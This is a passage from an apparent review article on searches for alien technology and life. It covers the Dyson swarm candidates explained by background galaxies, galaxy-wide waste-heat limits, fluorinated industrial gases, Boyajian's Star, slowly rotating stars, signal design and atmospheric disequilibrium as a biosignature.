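The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) observed D and E in 2025. The fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test. A swarm at 180 kelvin would orbit within about 1 astronomical unit of such a dim star. From more than 200 parsecs away, the swarm would appear less than 0.01 arcseconds across, so JWST would see it and the star as a single point.

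Instead, the images show a second source about one arcsecond from each star. For D, the star supplies about 80 percent of the pair's combined light at 5.6 microns, 10 percent at 10 microns and 2 percent at 15 microns. The spectra of both second sources contain emission lines shifted far to the red by the expansion of the universe, which places them at cosmological distances. The source beside D appears to be a galaxy containing a dust-shrouded black hole, while the one beside E looks more like a galaxy forming stars rapidly behind dust.

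The result is clearer for D than for E. A bright clump of E's galaxy overlaps the star, so the team could measure the star's own light only at 5.6 microns and estimated it from a model at longer wavelengths. JWST's spectrum of E also shows only about a third of the 22-micron light that WISE recorded. Zackrisson and colleagues suggest that differences in the measured area or in background subtraction contributed, but the cause is unclear. The galaxy is still the main source of the light at 10 and 15 microns, so that light is no longer a reason to suspect a swarm around E.

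| Candidate | Fitted temperature | Fitted α | Evidence for a background source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 0.08 | Suggestive: radio source 1.3 arcseconds away |
| B | 275 K | 0.06 | Strong: radio source at the 12-micron position |
| C | 187 K | 0.14 | Strong: probable galaxy at the 12-micron position |
| D | 178 K | 0.16 | Confirmed by JWST |
| E | 180 K | 0.08 | Confirmed by JWST |
| F | 137 K | 0.03 | Marginal: slight shift, no second object identified |
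| G | 100 K | 0.13 | Confirmed by radio images |

The fits are those of the 2024 paper. Korn's team credits the same paper but lists F at 176 kelvin and 0.167.

F is now the only candidate without an identified second source nearby. This is weak support for a swarm, because no second source had been identified near D either until JWST observed it.

### How WISE's blur caused the error

WISE blurs a point of light over about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds at 22 microns. A star and a dusty galaxy one arcsecond apart therefore appear as a single spot, and the catalogue lists all of its light under the star. The galaxy is too faint at shorter wavelengths to affect the measurements there, so the combined data look like a normal M dwarf with an extra source of cool radiation, which is what the search was designed to find.

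Suazo's team tried to estimate this risk. They counted the galaxies with suitable infrared colours and calculated that roughly 12 stars in a million would have such a galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They multiplied this rate by the 200,000 or so stars with clear detections at 12 and 22 microns, and expected about two false alarms.

Zackrisson's team explains that the mistake was to assume those 200,000 stars were all bright enough to be in the sample on their own. Some may have passed the detection threshold only because a galaxy lay behind them. Multiplying by the full five million instead gives about 60 false alarms, which is too many because other filters would have caught any galaxy that was also visible in optical images. A proper estimate needs the number of galaxies red enough to pass every filter, and nobody has measured that number at the right brightness.

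Hot dust-obscured galaxies could explain all seven candidates if there were about 0.5 per square degree, assuming they can lie up to 3.25 arcseconds from the star, or about 6 if they must lie within one arcsecond. Surveys of the brightest ones find only 0.032 per square degree, but most of the candidates are about one magnitude fainter than those surveys' limit. Zackrisson's team thinks a tenfold increase per magnitude is reasonable, which would give about 0.3 per square degree, close to the lower requirement but far below the higher one. Ren, Garrett and Siemion had assumed a density of about 117 per square degree, which would put such a galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds of some 1,500 of the five million stars. The direct observations of D, E and G are much better evidence than any of these estimates.

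Checking for shifted positions early in the search would remove some false candidates, but it would not have removed candidate D. Proposed infrared telescopes that would survey wide areas at higher resolution would not launch until the 2030s.

### Whole galaxies

A civilization that had spread through a galaxy would change the galaxy's total light, so astronomers can look for its heat without separating individual stars. Chance alignments matter less in these searches, but galaxies also contain natural sources of infrared, including dust, young stars and active nuclei.

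In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies in WISE data for unusual infrared colours. According to Curtis and colleagues, ordinary dusty galaxies have the same colours as galaxies with a lot of waste heat, so the search could exclude only covering fractions above 50 to 80 percent.

In 2016, Brian Lacki looked for the coldest case, a galaxy completely enclosed by an opaque screen just above the temperature of the microwave background. The search covered roughly three million galaxies, and no source in the Planck satellite's catalogue had the right spectrum. Lacki concluded that Type III civilizations, which use all of a galaxy's starlight, effectively do not exist in the observable universe. That conclusion is broader than the evidence, because a galaxy with half its starlight covered, or one with a warmer screen, would not have the spectrum he looked for.

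B.-L. Huang and colleagues reported much tighter limits in 2026. From WISE data on about 20,000 nearby galaxies, they put the covering fraction below 1.7 to 2.9 percent for temperatures of 150 to 600 kelvin. Curtis's team, which ran a competing search, argues that these figures are caps on flux and can't be used to detect anything. Huang's method counts all of a galaxy's light at 12 and 22 microns, plus a margin for error, as possible waste heat, without subtracting what stars, dust or a black hole contribute. A galaxy with a swarm would therefore have a higher cap, and the result would not distinguish it from a dusty galaxy.

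Such a cap can still be a valid upper limit, and it does not depend on a model of dust. But the published percentages come from dividing the sample's median cap by the starlight of a typical Milky Way-like galaxy, so they do not limit α in any particular galaxy. The method also excludes galaxies whose colours resemble those of starbursts or active nuclei, and a galaxy full of waste heat could have such colours.

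### Testing a search with artificial signals

To detect waste heat from a galaxy, astronomers have to predict how much infrared the galaxy would emit without it. Curtis's team did this for 129 nearby galaxies, using brightness measurements in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. They fitted each galaxy once with a model of stars, gas, dust and an active nucleus, and once with a Dyson swarm added to that model.

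The two models can differ because dust blocks blue light more than red, whereas the model swarm dims all colours equally. Since a model with more adjustable quantities nearly always fits better, the team compared the fits with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable quantities, n the number of bands and L the likelihood of the data under the best fit. Lower is better. The swarm adds two quantities, its covering fraction and temperature, which cost it 2 ln 24, or about 6.4 points. The team counted a detection only if the swarm model still won by more than 8 points. For that, the swarm must make the data about 1,300 times as likely.

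No galaxy passed. To find out whether a real swarm would have passed, Curtis's team ran an injection test, which adds an artificial signal of known strength to real data and checks whether the usual analysis finds it. The team made eleven versions of each galaxy's data, with 300-kelvin swarms blocking 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 50 percent of the starlight, for a total of 1,419 tests.

On average, the analysis underestimated the covering fractions only slightly. In elliptical galaxies, which usually have little dust, it found half the swarms when α was 4 to 5 percent and all of them when α was 25 percent. In spirals, α had to be about 20 percent for it to find half. Because the artificial swarms follow the same formula as the model in the fit, the test is less informative about swarms with a wide range of temperatures.

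The recovery rates turn the null result into a limit on how common such galaxies are. If a fraction f of galaxies had swarms, and the analysis could detect a swarm in N of those it examined, the chance of finding none would be (1 − f)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest f compatible with the null result at 95 percent confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

At α = 25 percent, the analysis detected 112 of the 129 artificial swarms, so fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have swarms of that size. At 10 percent it detected 28, which gives a limit of 10.1 percent, and at 5 percent it detected 19, which gives a limit of 14.6 percent. These limits apply to swarms near 300 kelvin, and only if the 129 galaxies represent galaxies in general. The atlas they come from covers many types of galaxy but is not necessarily a random sample.

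Active nuclei remain the main confounder. The galaxy M77 has a dust-covered nucleus with a smooth infrared spectrum, and the swarm model fitted it with α = 0.18, although the comparison between models was inconclusive. When the team excluded the central 34 arcseconds, α dropped to 0.10. Some light from the nucleus still leaks into the outer region, so even the lower value is not evidence of a swarm. Conversely, when the team fitted the no-swarm model to galaxies containing artificial swarms, the fit attributed the swarms' heat to active nuclei or bursts of star formation that did not exist. An elliptical galaxy that seems to have a bright nucleus in the infrared but shows no other sign of one would therefore be a good place to look for a swarm.

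### What the null results exclude

| Search | Sample | Temperature | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 galaxies | Warm enough for WISE | α above 50 to 80 percent |
| Lacki | About 3 million galaxies | Just above 2.7 K | Complete enclosure |
| Huang and colleagues | About 20,000 galaxies | 150 to 600 K | Typical heat above 1.7 to 2.9 percent of the Milky Way's starlight |
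| Curtis and colleagues, each galaxy | 129 galaxies | Above 100 K | α above 0.3 percent in the median quiet galaxy, but only above 50 to 70 percent in some with dusty nuclei |
| Curtis and colleagues, population | 129 galaxies | 300 K | α of 25 percent in more than 2.6 percent of galaxies |

The 0.3 percent limit is the most waste heat that the measurements allow. It is lower than the 4 to 5 percent needed for a detection because a detection requires enough heat to make the swarm model clearly better.

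The 2022 upper limit remains the useful one for individual stars. The 2024 search does not lower it, because its filters would also discard some real swarms, and calculating a limit from its result would require knowing how many. Swarms around young or variable stars could fail several of the tests. The search also excluded more than nine in ten of its original five million stars because WISE had not detected them at both 12 and 22 microns, and it could have missed a small swarm around a faint star for the same reason.

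Cold partial swarms are largely untested. Hephaistos's initial models and Curtis's limits go down only to 100 kelvin. Below about 25 kelvin, a swarm emits outside all 24 bands, so any amount of cold waste heat can fit the data if the galaxy is assumed to have more stars. Lacki's search reached lower temperatures but only for completely enclosed galaxies. None of these searches covers the haloes at 10 to 30 kelvin that Garrett predicts.

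A civilization that wanted a lasting energy supply could also enclose a great many red dwarfs without much effect on its galaxy's total light. Lacki pointed out in 2019 that the brightest stars produce most of a galaxy's light, while faint ones are far more numerous and last much longer. Even the strictest limit, 0.3 percent of the starlight, would allow a civilization in a galaxy as luminous as the Milky Way to use on the order of the output of 100 million Suns.

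## Artificial gases, structures and signals: looking for what nature does not make

A civilization may use too little energy for infrared surveys to detect and still alter its surroundings in ways that nature would not. Humans, for example, have released refrigerants that no known volcano, lightning storm or organism makes. Unlike waste heat, such traces are not guaranteed to exist, since a civilization can do without refrigerants. The advantage of searching for them is that some have no known natural source.

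### Industrial gases

When a planet passes in front of its star, some starlight crosses the planet's atmosphere on its way to us, and each gas there absorbs particular wavelengths. The observable is the amount of a gas, and the baseline is the amount that the planet's rocks, lightning, sunlight-driven chemistry and organisms could supply.

Lightning and volcanoes produce nitrogen dioxide, so its natural baseline is well above zero. Vidal and colleagues give concentrations on Earth that range from 20 parts per trillion in remote places to more than 45 parts per billion in industrial regions, mostly from burning fuel. On another planet, the gas would indicate industry only if there were more of it than lightning and volcanoes could produce, and we can only guess at that maximum for an unfamiliar planet.

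Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the standard refrigerants, are less likely to have a natural source. Vidal's team knows of no natural process that makes trichlorofluoromethane, one of the most common CFCs. But CFCs produce a faint signal. *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases* (2023) collects estimates that JWST would need 100 to 500 hours to detect them even under the most favourable assumptions. The telescope could make these observations only while the planet was crossing its star.

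The same paper presents nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃) and sulfur hexafluoride (SF₆) as better candidates. Life on Earth makes no molecule with a nitrogen–fluorine or sulfur–fluorine bond, and no fully fluorinated molecule of any kind. Industry uses both gases for properties that do not depend on the species using them, so the paper proposes that they may be universal technosignatures. This proposal generalizes from one biosphere and one industrial history, but guessing which chemicals are useful still seems safer than guessing what aliens want to say.

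Carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄), a by-product of aluminium smelting, is a less certain case. Vidal and colleagues call it purely artificial in one passage, but elsewhere they allow for a low geological background, which they expect to be undetectable from another star.

| Gas | Parts per trillion in Earth's air | Lifetime in the air | Increase needed to reach 1 part per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF₄ | About 85 | 50,000 years | 12,000-fold |
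| SF₆ | 12.2 | About 1,000 years | 82,000-fold |
| NF₃ | 2.5 | More than 500 years | 400,000-fold |

*Artificial Greenhouse Gases as Exoplanet Technosignatures* (2024) simulates observations of five fluorinated gases at 1, 10 and 100 parts per million with JWST and LIFE, a proposed space interferometer. Those amounts would warm a Mars-like planet by roughly 1 to 40 kelvin. Leaks from factories like ours would not produce such high concentrations. A search at these levels is therefore a search for civilizations that warm planets on purpose, or for what Vidal's team calls service worlds, planets used for industry with almost no life on them.

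Long-lived gases could also let astronomers detect an industry long after it had stopped. Carbon tetrafluoride from a few centuries of smelting, for example, would linger for tens of thousands of years. Several industrial gases together would be stronger evidence than one. So would a gas that built up and then declined quickly, as CFCs have begun to do on Earth since governments restricted them.

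### Boyajian's Star

A planet that passes in front of its star produces a smooth, U-shaped dip in brightness that repeats every orbit. A large artificial structure might produce a lopsided or jagged dip, and the depth of the dip might change as the builders added to the structure. The baseline is the set of dips that planets, companion stars and dust can cause.

The best-known anomaly is in data from NASA's Kepler telescope. In 2016 Tabetha Boyajian and colleagues described ten dips in the light of the star KIC 8462852. The dips were irregular in shape and timing, and the deepest was more than 20 percent. Jupiter would block about 1 percent of the Sun's light. Several astronomers discussed a swarm of artificial structures as one possible cause.

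As with whole galaxies, colour can help distinguish dust from opaque panels, because dust blocks blue light more than red, while panels block both equally. When the star dimmed again in 2017, Boyajian and a large group of observers measured the dips in several colours and found them deeper in the blue. A radio search of the star at the Hat Creek observatory found nothing, and Vidal and colleagues now say the cause is almost certainly dust.

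The colour measurements rule out opaque structures as the main cause of the 2017 dips. Kepler recorded the earlier, much deeper dips in a single broad band, so nobody can apply this colour test to them. It is reasonable to infer that both sets of dips had the same cause, but the colour measurements do not show this.

### Stars that spin too slowly

Technology might also take energy from a star's rotation. Torlakcik (2026), in *Stellar J-Harvesting*, proposes looking for stars that rotate more slowly than similar stars do (J is the symbol for angular momentum). Rotational energy falls as the square of the rotation period, so if engineers extract a fraction f of it,

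P_new / P_old = (1 − f)^(−1/2).

Removing 75 percent of a star's rotational energy doubles its rotation period, and removing 99 percent multiplies it by ten. The Sun's rotation holds about 2.3 × 10³⁵ joules. Extracting half of that over a billion years would supply about 10¹⁸ watts, a hundred-millionth of the Sun's output, and the waste heat would be far too faint for any infrared survey to detect.

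The usual way to spot a slow rotator is to predict its period from its age, but astronomers often estimate the age from the period. Torlakcik avoids this circle by comparing each star only with others of similar colour and surface gravity. Within each such group, the star's score is

z = (log P − median log P) / σ,

where σ is the spread of log P in the group. The search began with a catalogue of rotation periods for 34,030 Kepler stars. Eight filters removed stars likely to rotate slowly for natural reasons, such as ageing stars that have begun to swell, stars with known companions and stars poor in heavy elements. That left 6,725.

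Two stars scored above 4. KIC 6606183 rotates once every 61 days and KIC 9834255 once every 65, but stars of their estimated ages should take 5 to 10. If energy extraction slowed them, engineers would have had to remove at least 95 percent of their rotational energy.

Torlakcik does not claim a detection, and both stars have more ordinary explanations. The main catalogue did not list either star's heavy-element content, so the filter let them through by default. Data from the Gaia satellite put KIC 6606183 at about a quarter of the Sun's heavy-element content, below the filter's cutoff, and such stars normally brake less. Gaia also found an irregularity in that star's position that suggests an unseen companion. Some of Gaia's measurements of KIC 9834255 contain blended light, probably from a neighbour.

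No star exceeded 5σ, so the paper puts the share of stars with strong signals of this kind below 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ at 95 percent confidence. This limit covers fewer cases than it seems to, because a 5σ signal in a typical group means a rotation period ten times longer than that of the star's peers, and the catalogue contains no periods above about 70 days. A typical 5σ star could therefore appear in it only if its peers rotated in less than a week. A star like the Sun, which rotates in about 25 days, would have dropped out of the catalogue long before engineers had slowed it that much.

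The motive for building such equipment is also weak. Torlakcik argues that it would need less material than a swarm that intercepts all the starlight, but one version, a superconducting loop the size of Earth's orbit, would deliver far less power. With the dimensions given in the paper and the density of a metal, the loop would have a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁶ kilograms. The thin film that Garrett assumes for cold haloes could collect the same power as the loop from sunlight at Earth's distance with roughly a thousandth of that mass.

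### Nine axes of merit

Gases, dips and slow rotation have different strengths, which makes it hard to decide how to divide telescope time among them. *Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (Sheikh, 2019) sets out a framework for such comparisons, which grew out of a 2018 NASA workshop. The table applies it to the three traces above. The entries are judgements, and astronomers might disagree about some of them.

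| Axis | Question | Industrial gases | Odd dips | Slow rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing capability | Do the instruments exist? | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Cost | How much money and telescope time? | High | Low, with archive data | Low, with archive data |
| Ancillary benefits | What do we learn if there are no aliens? | Atmospheric chemistry | Dust around stars | How stars brake |
| Detectability | How far does the signal exceed the noise? | Very little at Earth's levels | Far, for a large structure | Little, unless most of the energy is gone |
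| Duration | How long does the trace last? | Up to tens of thousands of years | As long as the structure holds together | Perhaps the rest of the star's life |
| Ambiguity | Can nature imitate it? | Rarely for CFCs, easily for nitrogen dioxide | Easily | Easily |
| Extrapolation | How far beyond our technology is it? | Not far | Very far | Very far |
| Inevitability | What share of civilizations would produce it? | Unknown | Unknown | Probably small |
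| Information | What would a detection tell us? | Something about industry | Size and shape | Very little |

*Searches for Technosignatures in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2019) frames the inevitability question more bluntly, as how contrived a civilization's motives and abilities would have to be. Waste heat does best by this measure because any large user of energy must emit it, though Sheikh marks it down somewhat because a civilization must first build the megastructure. Narrow-band radio signals, by contrast, have hardly any natural imitators but depend heavily on the sender's wishes.

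The axes do not add up to a single score, because any weighting depends on how common and long-lived one thinks civilizations are, and nobody knows. The axes also overlap. Supposing a bigger machine makes a proposal more detectable but requires more extrapolation. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) points out that four of the nine axes are practical matters of our own technology, and it recommends pursuing many methods because we do not know which will work. Sheikh thinks that poor funding has given the practical axes too much weight, so that many searches with stronger scientific merits have never been done. Yet astronomers have also neglected some searches that do very well on the practical axes, notably searches of archival data collected for other purposes.

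### Ranking what looks odd

All the searches so far start from an idea of what somebody might build, but anomaly detection looks for anything unusual. An astronomer chooses some measurements, estimates which values are usual for each kind of object, scores every object by how far its values are from those, and examines the objects with the highest scores. Torlakcik's z is a simple score of this kind, based on one measurement. With thousands of measurements per object, a neural network can learn to compress the data into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. It rebuilds unfamiliar patterns less accurately than common ones, so the error can serve as the score.

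Neural networks can also search for a specified kind of signal. In 2023 Ma and colleagues used one to reanalyse 120 terabytes of data from the Green Bank radio telescope. Vidal's team reports that the reanalysis produced fewer false positives than earlier analyses and found eight new signals of interest. Later observations of the same targets did not detect the signals again. Ma's team had trained the network on real data with artificial signals inserted, so the search still depended on assumptions about what a transmission looks like.

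An outlier is unusual only relative to the chosen measurements, comparison group and threshold. Every ranking has a top object, even if all the objects are natural. A high score also doesn't translate directly into a small probability. If Torlakcik's scores followed a bell curve, 6,725 stars should include about 153 slow rotators above 2σ, 9 above 3σ and 0.2 above 4σ. The actual counts were 23, 6 and 2. Real populations often have a narrow middle and a long tail, which makes a score of 4 less surprising than it would be under a bell curve.

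Small groups cause the opposite problem, because an extreme star widens the spread that the algorithm measures it against. In a group of ten, no star can score much above 3, however slowly it rotates.

In 1964 Nikolai Kardashev thought two newly discovered radio sources might be artificial, but both turned out to be quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies. Vidal and colleagues warn against an "alien-of-the-gaps" attitude, attributing every puzzle to aliens. They also warn against a "nature-of-the-gaps" attitude, insisting on excluding every natural mechanism before considering technology. Scientists who do this will never consider technology, because they can always propose another natural mechanism. How much an unexplained outlier should count depends on how likely technology was to begin with and on how many natural causes scientists have not yet thought of.

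### From pulsars to fireflies

The most famous false alarm came from pulsars, spinning neutron stars that sweep a beam of radio waves past us. The first one, discovered in 1967, pulsed every 1.3 seconds, and no known natural object produced pulses so short and regular. Cocconi and Morrison had predicted that a beacon would pulse on a timescale of about a second. The discoverers considered an artificial origin and delayed their announcement until they had a physical explanation.

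The mistake was to treat regularity as a mark of design. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, does not distinguish messages from natural signals either. It is low for a pulsar and at its maximum for random static, both of which are natural, and a message could fall anywhere between them.

*Limits of Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2021) uses a toy model of a pulsed laser to argue that a signal can be detected without overpowering the background. It only has to make the received data distinguishable from noise alone. This raises the question of which signals are easiest to distinguish from what is already in the sky.

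Brooks, Janin and colleagues (2025), in *A Firefly-inspired Model for Deciphering the Alien*, drew on the way fireflies signal. Where several species share a meadow, each has evolved a distinct flash pattern that lets females recognize males of their own species. Flashing also uses energy and attracts predators, so evolution favours patterns with little light. An observer can tell the patterns apart without knowing that they are used for mating.

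The team replaced the other species with pulsars. From a catalogue of 3,724 they selected 158 that lie within 5 kiloparsecs (about 16,000 light-years) and are bright enough at 1,400 megahertz. They reduced each to its period and its duty cycle, the share of the period during which the pulse is on. To compare two signals, the program tried different alignments and found the longest stretch during which both were on or both were off. Dividing this by the longer of the two periods gave their similarity. An artificial signal's total cost was

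C = 100 × [w s + (1 − w) e],

where s is its average similarity to the pulsars, e its duty cycle (standing for energy use) and w the importance of being different. For five values of w from 0 to 1, the program calculated C across a grid of 100 by 100 combinations of period and duty cycle, within the range of typical pulsars, and kept the cheapest.

There were only two solutions. Every tested value of w that gave energy any weight produced the same best signal, with very brief pulses. When energy had no weight (w = 1), the best signal had a period just under 25 milliseconds and was on 36 percent of the time, a duty cycle 92 times that of the first signal.

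At w = 1, two real pulsars matched or beat the artificial signal. Both have periods under 10 milliseconds, which suggests that they are old pulsars spun up by gas from a companion star. When Brooks and colleagues extended the search to such short periods, it produced an artificial signal that beat both. They report that the original signal beat 99.78 percent of the pulsars. This figure appears to come from a fitted bell curve, because two of the 158 pulsars, or 1.3 percent, matched or beat that signal.

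The firefly idea affects the results less than the description suggests. At w = 0 similarity has no weight in the formula, so the briefest pulse wins, and the same pulse wins up to w = 0.8. Only the last case is about standing out, and its solution lies near the edge of the permitted range and moves when that edge moves. The paper acknowledges that solutions tend towards the boundaries and attributes this to the simplicity of an on–off code. It presents the model as a thought experiment, and its useful suggestion is to compare a signal with its natural neighbours before asking what it means.

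The model still depends on assumptions about the sender. A civilization using it would have to want an audience and know which pulsars that audience can see. If it also wanted to match a pulsar's radio brightness, it would need about 10²³ watts, or one four-thousandth of the Sun's output.

### Messages that look like noise

A sender who cares more about efficiency than about attracting attention might be impossible to recognize. Lachmann, Newman and Moore prove a version of this for electromagnetic signals in *The Physical Limits of Communication*.

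Lachmann and his co-authors start from Claude Shannon's result that a channel carries the most information when all possible messages are equally likely. The stream then looks random to anyone who does not know the code, because any visible pattern would be a repetition that a better code could have removed. They apply this result to a sender who has a fixed amount of energy and can use any arrangement of photons. Shannon's formula for information has the same form as the formula for thermodynamic entropy, so the arrangement that maximizes one also maximizes the other. Physicists already knew that, for photons with a fixed average energy, entropy is highest in black-body radiation, the glow of a perfect thermal emitter. The most efficient message therefore has the spectrum of a warm object, and its apparent temperature depends on the power and on the size and separation of the two antennas.

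The proof has an exception that matters for astronomers. It assumes that the receiver can measure the directions or positions of arriving photons as well as their energy, timing and polarization. If the sender does not use direction, or is broadcasting to receivers at unknown places, the best spectrum is that of a black body in a one-dimensional world. At photon energy E and temperature T (in energy units), the two spectra have the forms

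three dimensions: E³ / (e^(E/T) − 1)

one dimension: E / (e^(E/T) − 1).

Towards long wavelengths the first falls off as E² while the second levels out, so a telescope could tell them apart. Under the theorem, an ideal private link is therefore better hidden than an ideal broadcast, and most searches look for broadcasts.

*Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) argues that even the private link would look odd. Stars are not perfect black bodies, because atoms in their atmospheres absorb particular wavelengths. Among 789,593 stellar spectra in one survey, astronomers found only 17 that matched a black body to within about 1 percent, probably young white dwarfs, so a perfect match would be a reason to look more closely. A sensible engineer would not use the whole spectrum, because interstellar gas absorbs some wavelengths almost completely and a narrow-band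 laser can carry nearly as much information per photon. A signal that skipped only the absorbed wavelengths would have unnaturally sharp gaps.

These objections imply that the carrier would be easier to find, but the content would be just as random. An efficiently coded laser signal would look like noise within its narrow band, and only the narrowness of that band would reveal that it was artificial.

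Our instruments can also miss the structure in a signal. One optical search at Harvard was triggered only if at least 100 photons per square metre arrived within 5 nanoseconds. A transmitter sending much shorter pulses in quick succession could deliver almost 2 × 10¹⁰ photons per second to each square metre without triggering the detector, which would register them as a steady glow. This flux is close to that of Alpha Centauri A, one of the nearest stars.

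### Technology that blends in

Technology might escape notice because its signals are efficiently coded, or because its makers show restraint. *Decolonizing technosignatures* (Neilson, 2026) argues that astronomers are mostly searching for pollution, since they can recognize only large departures from nature. Neilson, an astronomer of Mi'kmaw and settler identity, connects this to a Western habit of placing humans above the rest of nature. Many Indigenous traditions treat animals, water and air as kin. A society that did so would build technology that supports its surroundings, and would be unlikely to leave a trace we could detect. Societies that pollute enough for us to detect may also do so only briefly, because they either destroy themselves or change.

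The selection effect is real whether or not its cultural explanation is right, but harmless technology can also be conspicuous. A radio beacon need not damage anything, and a society that kept its planet's climate steady for millions of years might leave behind an unusual atmosphere. Neilson similarly raises the possibility that supportive technology might make a planet's natural signs of life stronger than expected. To recognize that, astronomers would need to know how strong those signs should be without technology.

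This case blurs the line between biology and technology, and Likavčan (2026), in *Substrate-Agnostic 3x*, argues that the line is mostly a convention. Tarter defined technosignatures by how technology modifies its environment. When organisms such as beavers, ants, corals and earthworms modify the environment in which they evolve, biologists call it niche construction. On this view, a technosignature is a special case of niche construction, and whether to call a trace biological or technological depends on which organisms made it. Astronomers may never have enough information about a trace to decide which it is.

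Likavčan is persuasive about the traces themselves, as Vidal and colleagues' example of farmland in a satellite image shows. The colour of the crop is a sign of life, and the straight edges of the field are a sign of technology. The distinction between life and technology still matters when setting the baseline. Someone looking for technology has to rule out organisms as the source, so the argument for nitrogen trifluoride depends partly on no known organism making it. For someone looking for any kind of life, a microbe that made the gas would be a discovery.

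## Signs of life in the state of a whole planet

Organisms change their surroundings without any technology, and on Earth they have changed the whole atmosphere. In 1965 the British chemist James Lovelock proposed looking for life on other planets by this effect. Two gases that react with each other should not coexist for long, so if an atmosphere contains both, something must be replenishing at least one. Earth's oxygen destroys methane within about ten years, but the air always contains some because microbes keep making more. The state in which gases have not finished reacting is called chemical disequilibrium. An astronomer can look for it without knowing what the organisms are made of, assuming only that they give off gases fast enough to maintain it.

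In December 1990 NASA's Galileo spacecraft flew past Earth on its way to Jupiter. Carl Sagan and colleagues used its instruments to look for life as if they knew nothing about the planet. In 1993 they reported abundant oxygen, far more methane than chemical equilibrium would allow, and a widespread surface pigment that absorbs red light. They concluded that together these strongly suggested life. Galileo also detected narrow-band, pulsed radio transmissions, which they thought only intelligence could explain.

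Sagan's team called this a control experiment. It showed that such methods can identify a planet like ours from close by, but not how often they would wrongly indicate life on a dead planet, because nobody has a lifeless Earth to compare with.

### How far a planet is from equilibrium

Lovelock tried to quantify the disequilibrium of the planets in 1975, but he had poor data on their atmospheres. Krissansen-Totton, Bergsman and Catling (2015) made the first rigorous calculation in *On detecting biospheres from chemical thermodynamic disequilibrium in planetary atmospheres*. They calculated the available Gibbs energy, Φ, which is the useful work that chemical reactions could do if a sample of a planet's air were sealed at the planet's surface temperature and pressure and every possible reaction ran to its end.

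For a mixture of ideal gases, the Gibbs energy is

G = Σ nᵢ [ΔGᵢ° + RT ln(P nᵢ / n)],

where nᵢ is the amount of gas i, n the total amount, ΔGᵢ° the energy of forming that gas from its elements, R the gas constant, T the temperature and P the pressure. (The team added a correction for gases that are not ideal, which matters on Venus.) Starting from the observed amounts, a computer searches for the amounts that make G as small as possible without creating or destroying any atoms. Those are the equilibrium amounts, and

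Φ = G(observed) − G(equilibrium).

If the planet has an ocean, the calculation also includes water and dissolved substances, and must conserve electric charge.

| Body | Φ, joules per mole of atmosphere | Main mismatch | Main source of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 0.001 | Hydrogen cyanide and carbon monoxide with hydrogen | Sunlight, and gas rising from the hot interior |
| Venus | 0.06 | Sulfur with carbon dioxide | Sunlight |
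| Uranus | At most 0.097 | Trace gases | Uncertain |
| Titan, without its lakes | 1.2 | Ethane and acetylene with hydrogen | Sunlight |
| Earth, atmosphere only | 1.5 | Oxygen with methane | Life |
| Mars | 136 | Carbon monoxide with oxygen | Sunlight |
| Earth, atmosphere and ocean | 2,326 | Nitrogen and oxygen with liquid water | Life |

Earth's air alone is unremarkable by this measure, and Mars scores about ninety times higher. Earth stands out only once the calculation includes the ocean, where nitrogen, oxygen and water should react to form nitric acid:

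2N₂ + 5O₂ + 2H₂O → 4H⁺ + 4NO₃⁻.

At equilibrium most of the oxygen would be gone and the sea would have a pH of 1.7. The reaction is so slow that lightning, its main natural trigger, would need 20 to 200 million years to use up the oxygen. Meanwhile photosynthesis replaces the oxygen, and bacteria turn nitrate back into nitrogen.

Oxygen and methane, the classic pair, account for only 1.3 joules per mole, because there is so little methane. The pair is still good evidence of life because methane disappears quickly. To keep it at 1.7 parts per million with a lifetime of ten years, something must supply about 3 × 10¹³ moles a year, which is more than nonliving sources could plausibly provide. The main attraction of the energy calculation is that, unlike this argument, it doesn't require an estimate of what a planet's rocks can supply.

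The energy calculation has a different weakness, because its result depends on which parts of the planet are included. Krissansen-Totton and colleagues left out the crust because telescopes cannot measure its composition on a distant planet. They also found that if Earth had a tenth as much seawater, Φ would be 413 joules per mole, only three times the value for Mars. Astronomers may be able to detect an ocean by starlight glinting off it, but measuring its depth is much harder.

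### Why a large imbalance can be a bad sign

Every atmosphere receives energy that can push it out of chemical equilibrium. In *Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2017), Walker, Bains and colleagues list starlight, volcanic gases, tides and internal heat as energy sources that would also exist on a lifeless planet. On Mars, sunlight splits carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide and oxygen, which greatly affect the overall mixture because the air is so thin. Venus has about 6,600 times as much atmosphere above each square metre as Mars, as well as gases that help carbon monoxide and oxygen recombine, so similar sunlight leaves much less chemical energy per mole of atmosphere.

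Organisms can also reduce an imbalance. Wogan and Catling (2019), in *When is chemical disequilibrium in Earth-like planetary atmospheres a biosignature*, simulated Earth about four billion years ago, first without life and then with microbes that lived on chemicals rather than light. Because the volcanic output of that time is uncertain, they tried rates from 1 to 25 times the modern one. The lifeless Earth had a relatively large imbalance because volcanoes kept adding hydrogen and carbon monoxide to an atmosphere that also contained carbon dioxide, above an ocean of water. Some of the simulated microbes lived by the reaction

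CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O,

and others consumed carbon monoxide. Together they used up nearly all the energy that had been available before they appeared. If a planet still has plenty of easily usable chemical energy, then, probably nothing is there to use it. Wogan and Catling call this an anti-biosignature.

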